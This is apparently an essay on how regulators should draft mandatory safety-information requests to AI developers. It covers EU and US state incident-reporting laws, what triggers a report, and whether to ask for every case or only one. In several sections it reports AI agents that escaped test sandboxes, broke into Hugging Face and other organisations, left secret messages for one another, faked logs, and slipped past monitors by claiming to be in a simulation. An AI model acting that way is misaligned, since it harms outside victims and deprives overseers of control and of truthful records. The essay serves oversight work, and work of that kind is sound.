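# How regulators should specify mandatory safety-information requests to AI developers

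## Who asks AI developers for safety information, and what a request contains

An information request is a legally binding demand that a company supply information to a public authority. Carmakers, drug companies and banks have answered such demands for decades. AI developers are newer to them. Their duties to report on safety began to apply in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and will begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The information covers incidents, test results and developers' own assessments of what their models might do.

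What a regulator learns depends on how it drafts the request. A developer may report forty cases if it has to list every occasion on which a model broke into an outside computer, but may report only the mildest if it has to describe just one, and either answer would be true. The central drafting question is whether to ask for every relevant case, a single case or something in between. The answer depends partly on who is asking, under what power, and on the other terms of the request.

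### Why regulators depend on developers

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying reporting by Euronews, describes two incidents. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out computer tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies told EU officials about the incidents themselves, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

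If an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another organization's machines, the victim may find traces of the break-in. Those traces will not show what task the agent had, which barriers it got past to escape, or in how many earlier test runs it had tried the same thing and failed. An attempt that fails inside the test environment is recorded only in the developer's logs, and no outsider would know to ask about it. Outsiders face the same difficulty on a larger scale with models that a company uses internally and has not released.

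*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included Google DeepMind staff, described an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Public records did little to reduce this deficit. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports at the time, but they concerned tangible harms from systems already in use. They did not cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, or risks that developers foresaw.

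Kolt and colleagues proposed sorting the information by who should receive it. Details of training runs and planned uses would go only to governments. Reports of risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that filed their own reports. They acknowledged that companies may fear lawsuits, that agencies may lack the staff to understand what they receive, and that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less.

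By then, the United States had made a first attempt at compulsory reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government "information, reports, or records" about training, about who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and about red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As Kolt and colleagues pointed out, the order did not specify what those reports had to contain. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to supply some of the missing detail, under which developers would send quarterly notices and answer the department's follow-up questions. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order the proposal was based on.

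### Standing duties

A standing duty is written into a statute and applies to every company that meets its conditions, so no official has to send a request. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) makes the case for such duties on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, saying that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all report consistently or in enough detail.

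California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident, a defined class of serious events, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Counsel Stack has the text of the reporting section, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the dates.

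Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) also send the California office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internally used models public, but late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The office's first annual report on incidents, which will be anonymised, is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so the law has been in force for almost a year without an official public count of incidents.

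New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes in March 2026. The changes bring the act close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and must do so sooner than in California. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The office can also write rules that add reporting duties, for example on what a developer must supply after an incident, so New York could correct a badly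 drafted request without a new statute.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of the act applies from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

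The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All of these providers must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The threshold for these additional duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Most of the companies concerned have signed a Code of Practice that explains the duties in detail. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the code's reporting deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports must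 include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which is considerably more than any of the three states requires.

A provider can decline to sign the Code, as Meta has, and show by other means that it complies. In its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns such providers that they may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

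### One-off demands

In a one-off demand, an official drafts questions for a named company. Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), the Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model for its technical documentation, or for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its own work.

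The European Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. It calls informal talks the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that more than 30 companies had received one by 1 September. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

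Bot Mutiny reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's hacking incidents after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. A request under Article 91 must be for assessing compliance with the act, so the dispute affects both what the office may ask and what it may punish.

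Staff also have to read the answers. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*. Given that staffing level and more than 30 companies answering, the office has reason to consider how many cases it wants from each.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can order companies to answer written questions even if it does not suspect a violation. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta. When it investigates a possible violation, it can instead issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony, and can ask a court to enforce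 it.

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can issue a notice requiring an online service to report on how it meets the government's basic safety expectations. The notice can require one report or a series at regular intervals, and a series can come close to a standing duty for that company. Four providers of AI companions received notices in October 2025. The power covers services that Australians use, so it would not ordinarily cover an AI model still being tested in a laboratory.

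### The parts of a request

A request has the same basic parts whatever its legal source. The following is an invented notice from an unnamed agency to a company called Northfield AI.

> Within 21 days of receiving this notice, Northfield AI shall list every occasion between 1 January and 30 June 2026 when one of its models, during a test, gained access to a computer outside the test environment without the owner's permission. For each occasion, Northfield shall enter the date, the model, the system reached and the length of the access in the attached table. If a search of its test logs finds no such occasion, Northfield shall state this and describe the search. The chief safety officer shall sign the answer. The agency will publish totals only. A false or incomplete answer may lead to a fine.

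| Part | What it settles | In the Northfield notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or condition that makes the report due | Receipt of the notice |
| Subject | The kind of event or document the agency wants to know about | Unauthorised access to outside computers during tests |
| Number of cases | How many matching cases the company must supply | Every occasion |
| Time window | The period the company must search | 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
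| Wording | Which events fall inside the definition | "gained access", "without the owner's permission" |
| Answer format | Free text, figures or fixed fields | A table with four fields |
| Signatory | The person who vouches for the answer | The chief safety officer |
| Deadline | How long the company has | 21 days |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see the answer | The public sees totals only |
| Penalty | The cost of a false, incomplete or missing answer | A fine |

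The parts affect one another. The words "gained access" let Northfield leave out every failed attempt. If the agency turned the notice into a standing duty, the trigger would become the break-in, the time window would have no end, and the deadline would need a starting point, such as the day someone at the company noticed the break-in.

Existing laws specify some of these parts and leave others to the drafter. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. People with authority to represent the company must supply the information. Lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send. The article does not specify the number of cases, the wording of the questions or the format of the answers, so officials at the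 AI Office choose these for each request.

The American state laws prescribe a short reporting form. In California and New York, it has four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The form has no separate item for the model's name, and the reporting sections do not specify who must sign. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill has the same four items for the form, but a later paragraph on what a developer's report must include lists only the first three, so a developer there could argue that the question about internal use is optional. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so an outsider could not easily discover that an answer lacked detail.

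### How many cases

The Northfield notice is a complete-list request, which covers every case that meets a stated definition. If the agency replaced "every occasion" with "one occasion", the notice would become a single-case request, which the company could satisfy by reporting one such case. A worst-cases request covers a fixed number of the most severe cases by a stated measure, such as "the five occasions on which the access lasted longest". The sentence in the notice about finding no such occasion calls for a nil return, a formal statement that the company searched and found no case to report.

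The state laws require a developer to report "any" critical safety incident, which amounts to requesting a complete list, one entry at a time. The word "any" is less reliable in a one-off question, because a company told to "describe any occasion on which a model gained access" could describe one occasion and maintain that it had answered.

California and New York do not require developers to file a report when they have had no incidents. If a developer files nothing for a year, the agency cannot tell whether the company had no incidents, failed to look for them, or found something and decided it did not qualify.

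## Deciding which events trigger a report

A company decides alone whether it must report an incident, by comparing what happened with the definition in the law. If it concludes that the incident falls outside the definition, the regulator receives nothing. A definition that is too narrow can therefore do more damage than a badly worded question, which at least produces an answer that an official can follow up.

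### The four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sets out the four categories in California's act, which are, in slightly simplified form:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
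2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

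Only the deception category can apply when nobody has come to harm. The others require different amounts of harm. One injured person is enough if the cause is a loss of control or tampering with the weights. A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

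According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the injury condition was added in the bill's final amendments. Without it, a developer would have had to report any theft of its weights. Under the amended text, a developer whose frontier model is stolen does not have to report the theft under that category until it leads to someone's injury or death.

### The Hugging Face break-in

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an internal test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. To get a true measure, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had also confined the models to an isolated environment. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model escaped onto the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might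 be storing the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

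In late August, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them limited access. Mission Local reports that they found about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it fell outside the three categories that require harm. OpenAI therefore owed California a report only if the break-in met every condition of the deception category.

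**Deception of the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it might count as deception that the agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. They also thought the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Nothing public then showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that they had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. It is hard to see faking logs as anything but deceiving whoever monitors them. But if OpenAI discovered the incident no later than 21 July, when it announced its agents' role, California's 15-day deadline had passed by 5 August, weeks before this evidence was public.

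The law excludes deception of the developer that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion, since the test was not, as far as they knew, meant to involve an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better than KQED's, although a developer could reply that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a test of hacking invites some deception.

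**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. A model that can hack by itself could do more damage than one that cannot, but the same is true of most improvements in capability, and this incident fell far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. However, the act's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53*, lists kinds of model behaviour that could lead to harm on that scale, including evading the developer's control, which OpenAI's agents did. The condition also lacks a baseline for measuring an increase, so a developer could argue that the break-in only revealed a risk that had existed since it trained the model.

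The state took the view that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, so the state may have based its position on weaker evidence of deception than is now available. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta about agents that had entered other organisations' systems.

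Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that came from the attorney general's own investigation. OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, which it said every major AI lab had identified. Under the incident-reporting law, a loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it also meets every condition of the deception category.

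### Why the definition misses so much

Each condition that a drafter adds with "and" lowers the chance that a report is required. Suppose a developer's lawyer thinks each of the three disputed conditions is 70% likely to be met. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The lawyer can then advise in good faith against reporting, even though each condition on its own is probably met.

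The conditions also depend on facts that a company may not have when it must decide whether to report. Whether an agent deceived anyone, or just took an unexpected route to its goal, may become clear only after weeks of reading logs. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because an incident report is supposed to start the process of producing that information. New York's law eases the problem a little, because a reasonable belief is enough to start its 72-hour reporting deadline. But the developer must still have reason to believe that there was deception and that catastrophic risk has increased. A company that investigates less will find fewer such reasons, and so have fewer reports to file. Duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment create a similar incentive to skip the assessment.

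A government would learn of an event that meets a harm threshold, such as fifty deaths, even without a special reporting law. It is much less likely to hear that a model escaped but happened to do little damage, or that a safeguard prevented harm at the last moment. Those near misses are also more frequent than disasters, so officials can learn more from them.

Outsiders can fill only some of this gap. California's reporting form is open to the public, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but a victim can report only what it noticed. And according to the text published by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, whereas it "may" review those from the public.

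### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act uses a wider range of harms. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

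Under the definition, a single death triggers a report, whatever the model was doing at the time, and nobody has to establish that the model deceived its developer. The definition still requires harm, so a model that breaks out of a test without damaging anything does not trigger a report.

The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the act's definition does not list such breaches. A company could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms. An official could answer that the Code would hardly set a deadline for something that nobody had to report. Lawyers could disagree about the Hugging Face incident on this point, and also because one of the models was unreleased and the act mainly regulates what companies put on the market.

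The Code does more than the state laws to make companies look for incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must monitor outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them. A developer that follows these rules will find it harder to claim that it did not know about an incident.

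### Broader triggers

Arnold and Llerena would replace the current test with one that requires developers to report any event likely to change how officials and the public understand the risks. They suggest three kinds of information that might qualify: anything unexpected, signs of advanced capabilities in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking, and demonstrated failures of safety or security. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Model theft would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

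They see room to require the state laws' reporting form for many more events because it is so short. The narrow definitions in today's laws could then apply to longer and more burdensome disclosures. They also want agencies to be able to revise the list of events by regulation, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine and well understood a few years later. Under California's reporting section, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal reporting schemes may stand in for the state's own, but not about which events must be reported. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

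The proposal identifies the right events, but it would be hard to apply as a legal test. A developer would have to guess what officials already believe to decide whether an event would change their understanding. The word "unexpected" is also a problem, because a company that would prefer not to report can claim that it foresaw this sort of behaviour, perhaps by citing an old risk assessment. A drafter could keep the aim but define the triggers as events that can be checked in logs. For example, the law could require a report whenever a model reaches a computer outside its test environment without permission, or whenever someone copies a model's weights without authorisation. The Hugging Face break-in would have met the first test as soon as OpenAI knew that the agents were its own.

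Settling such terms can take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares AI incident reporting with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Khan was commenting on OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, which would have required reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which that wording does not clearly cover.

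OpenAI has since tried a trigger that does not depend on harm. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. This suggests that a developer can identify and describe such events without waiting for an injury. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI chooses what to include. The gap between six published reports and more than 80 losses of control gives some idea of how much a voluntary scheme might leave out, although the two figures measure different things.

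### The case for a narrow trigger

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues against broad mandatory triggers. The forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It published the brief in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

The forum bases its argument on the difference between information sharing and incident reporting. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and everyone involved both gives and receives information. Incident reporting is mandatory and goes one way, from a company to an authority, after a specified event. Sharing depends on trust, and the forum expects companies to hold back if what they tell one another might expose them to penalties or lawsuits. It would therefore leave near misses and other early warnings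 mostly to voluntary channels, and keep mandatory reports for events that meet a precise definition tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It adds that a broad definition would bury important reports among trivial ones, and that a vague one would lead companies to report different things.

The points about vagueness and volume are sound, and the point about vagueness applies as much to the present state laws as to any broader replacement. But a broad trigger can still be precise, as "any unauthorised access to an outside computer" is, while the deception category is narrow and vague. If California had required a short notice of every loss of control, OpenAI would have filed more than 80, which a small office could read. A separate notice of every blocked attempt by every agent would be too many, and a periodic report of totals would make more sense for events that common. Arnold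 and Llerena also favour periodic reporting for less urgent matters.

The claim that mandatory reporting would discourage sharing is plausible but weaker. The brief gives no example of a company that withheld something from the forum because of a reporting law. If a developer must report an event whether or not it has told its competitors, keeping quiet in the forum does not release it from the duty. Silence would then help only a company that was already breaking the law and did not want to leave evidence. A legislature could reduce even that effect by barring regulators from using what companies say in the forum against them.

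A more basic problem with leaving near misses to the forum's own channel is that the information goes to other developers. The forum began its sharing agreement among member companies in March 2025, and it says the first year led to concrete safety improvements. It is still exploring whether to share information with governments. Developers can also brief officials voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they told EU officials about the summer's incidents. But KQED noted in July that those two were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence did not show they had had none. Meta later disclosed incidents of its own. A regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents or has chosen not to disclose them.

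The table compares how the existing definitions and Arnold and Llerena's proposal would treat four events. The entries are judgements about how the wording would probably apply.

| Event | State laws | EU act and Code | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model tries to leave its test environment and a barrier stops it | Only if every condition of the deception category holds | No | Yes, if the attempt was unexpected or showed advanced hacking ability |
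| A model breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt | Unclear; California said no | Arguable, with five days to report | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Arguable, with five days to report | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model, which seriously injures one person | Yes | Yes, within 15 days | Yes |

### A short notice first, details later

A law that requires two-stage reporting removes much of the conflict between reporting early and reporting accurately. The developer first sends a brief notice that something has happened, then a full account once it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where writing a long report would distract a company from containing the damage. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines lends the scheme some support, though the forum does not propose it. The forum argues that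 if a deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause, the result will be either an unreliable report or an unrealistic burden.

The EU's Code already requires reporting in stages. After the first report, a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The updates matter because the company has a say in when an incident counts as resolved, and could otherwise delay the final report by leaving the incident open. California's law requires only the first report. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", so it can also choose not to report the new information.

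The EU timetable would have matched the pace at which evidence emerged in the Hugging Face incident quite well. A five-day deadline counted from 21 July would have required a first notice by 26 July. OpenAI already knew which models were involved, whose systems they had entered and whether the attack was over, which was enough to write that notice. The first update would have been due around 23 August, close to when METR and Redwood published their findings about secret messages and faked logs. OpenAI would not have needed to settle whether the agents had deceived it until that update.

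Splitting the report also lets a drafter set a different trigger for each stage. The first can be broad and factual, because a notice takes little work to write. The second can apply to events above a certain severity, or to any notice that an official wants to know more about. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would suit a second report, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The agency then makes some of the judgement about what is serious, and it can compare notices from several companies. Under the present state laws, each developer decides on its own whether to tell the agency anything.

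## Asking for every case or for one

After choosing which events it wants to hear about, an agency has to decide how many of them a company must describe. A single case can prove that a behaviour occurs, but it cannot show how often it occurs, whether it is becoming more common or how severe it gets. An agency deciding whether to act usually needs to know at least one of these.

### Rates and trends

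To work out how often models escape from their test environments, an agency needs the number of escapes and the number of test runs in which a model could have escaped. Without the second number, more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI could mean that its models escape often or that it runs an enormous number of tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, although with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

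A rate also depends on the test that produced it. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed test environment) in 1.5% of runs in a set of experiments where it could not complete its task without escaping. The 21% rate came from a different test, so an official could not conclude from the two figures that Opus 5.5 was fourteen times safer. A company should therefore have to describe its test runs as well as count them.

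An agency that wants to track a trend should also ask how many runs a company monitored and whether its monitoring method changed. Suppose the company reports 40 escapes in 100,000 runs in one quarter and 60 in 300,000 runs in the next. The count has risen by half, but the rate has halved, from 0.04% to 0.02%. If the company also installed a better monitor between the two quarters, some of the 60 may be escapes that the old one would have missed, in which case the true rate has fallen by more than half.

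### What a "no" is worth

If a regulator asks "Are you aware of any case?", a company needs only one case to answer "yes", but "no" is a claim about every run in the period. The word "aware" weakens that claim, because a company that has never searched its logs can truthfully say "no".

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did during a run. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. It had scanned those in August and found a fourth incident, from January. If a regulator had asked on 31 July whether there were any more incidents, Anthropic could truthfully have replied that it knew of none.

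The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered these to the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This finding deserves far more trust than the same finding would have on 31 July, because the company had now searched more than 3,000 times as many transcripts.

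It could still be wrong. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

A company that reports no cases should therefore describe how it searched for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no examples of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside resources, but limits this to "cases where we ran an evaluation inside our sandbox tooling". Without that limit, a reader would assume that the search also covered evaluations run elsewhere. An agency can get this information from every company by asking each one which logs it searched, how it searched them and which it left out.

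### An example with 200 cases

Suppose Northfield, the invented company from the earlier notice, has logged 200 cases in which a model gained access to an outside computer during a test. In 196 of them the model did nothing further, and in the other four it copied private data.

If the agency asks for one occasion, Northfield can choose any of the 196 mild ones and still answer truthfully. Even if it chose at random, it would have only a 2% chance of describing a severe case.

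**Every case.** A complete list includes all four severe cases, but the official still has to recognise them. The table in Northfield's notice had no column for what the model did once it had access, so the official could read all 200 rows and not know which four were severe.

**A random sample.** Suppose the agency draws 20 of the 200 cases at random and asks for full details of those. The sample misses every severe case only if all four are among the 180 cases left out. The chance of that is:

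(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

The sample therefore has about a 35% chance of including at least one severe case. The agency would have to draw 32 cases for an even chance and 87, nearly half the list, for a 90% chance.

Sampling is much better at catching common problems. If Northfield had described 20 of the 200 cases as milder than they were, a random sample of 20 would include at least one misdescribed case about 89% of the time.

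When an agency asks for only the worst cases, the measure of severity and the honesty of the company ranking them matter more than the number of cases requested. Suppose four of a company's cases are severe. If the agency asks for the five occasions on which a model copied the most private data, it gets all four and one mild case. If it asks for the five longest periods of access, it may get none of the four, because a model can copy a database in minutes and then stop.

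An agency can also use an honest answer to a worst-cases request to judge the cases the company leaves out. If the fifth-worst case is harmless by the stated measure, the 195 ranked below it are harmless too, but if all five are severe, the agency knows it asked for too few.

| Request | Cases the agency reads in full | Severe cases it sees | What it can conclude about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
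| One case, which Northfield chooses | 1 | Probably none | Nothing |
| Complete list | 200 | All four, if the entries show what the model did | Nothing is left out, if the search was thorough |
| Random sample of 20 | 20 | At least one, about 35% of the time | A rough estimate of how common each kind of case is |
| Five worst, by data copied | 5 | All four, if Northfield ranks honestly | No other case is worse |

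### What a complete list adds, and what it costs

A request for a complete list leaves the company the least room to choose what to report, and it commits the company to a claim that others can disprove. If a victim or a former employee later produces a 201st case, that would show Northfield's list was incomplete. The same case would not contradict an answer to a request for a single case.

Asking for every case also reveals patterns. All four incidents that Anthropic described in September happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Seeing all four gives a regulator reason to find out which other developers use that partner, whereas one alone would have looked like an isolated mistake.

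The main objection to asking for every case is the volume. Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Some were failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. An official who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 incidents would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to read them all. Serious cases could easily go unread, a problem banking supervisors know well from reports of suspicious transactions.

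Language models have weakened this objection. A company that can have Claude review 9.2 million transcripts can also have it compile a list, and an agency could use a model to sort what it receives. Someone still has to check the output, though, and Anthropic's experience with its monitors suggests that the worst case may be one that an automated reader gets wrong. Smaller developers may also be less able to run searches on that scale.

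Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one case. Anthropic counted four incidents, but one was four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target, so the total could also be seven runs. The AISI test could be counted as one incident or nine. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but most people would call it one attack. A company can group cases to lower its total, or split mild cases to make a severe one harder to notice.

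Lawyers have similar arguments about what counts as one question. American federal courts limit how many written questions one side in a lawsuit may send the other. In *High Point Sarl v. Sprint Nextel Corporation et al* (2011), the parties disagreed about how many had been asked. High Point counted 31 by treating sub-questions about a common theme as one question. A regulator can avoid this kind of dispute by defining in its request what counts as one case. For example, it could count each run as one case and ask the company to mark runs that shared both a target and a cause.

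A complete-list request can also discourage a company from keeping records, because a company that logs less has less to list. The number of monitored runs helps here too. If Northfield reports that its cases fell from 200 to 50 and that it monitored a quarter as many runs, the official can see that the rate of cases has not changed. A duty to keep logs for a fixed period would address the problem more directly.

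### When one case is enough

A request for a single case is hard to evade. Describing one event takes little work, so a company cannot plausibly object to the burden. It has to produce a case or state that it has none, and one counterexample is enough to prove that statement false. These requests suit questions about what a model can do, such as whether any model has ever copied itself to an outside computer. They also suit emergencies, when an official needs to know within a day whether something has happened at all and can ask how often later.

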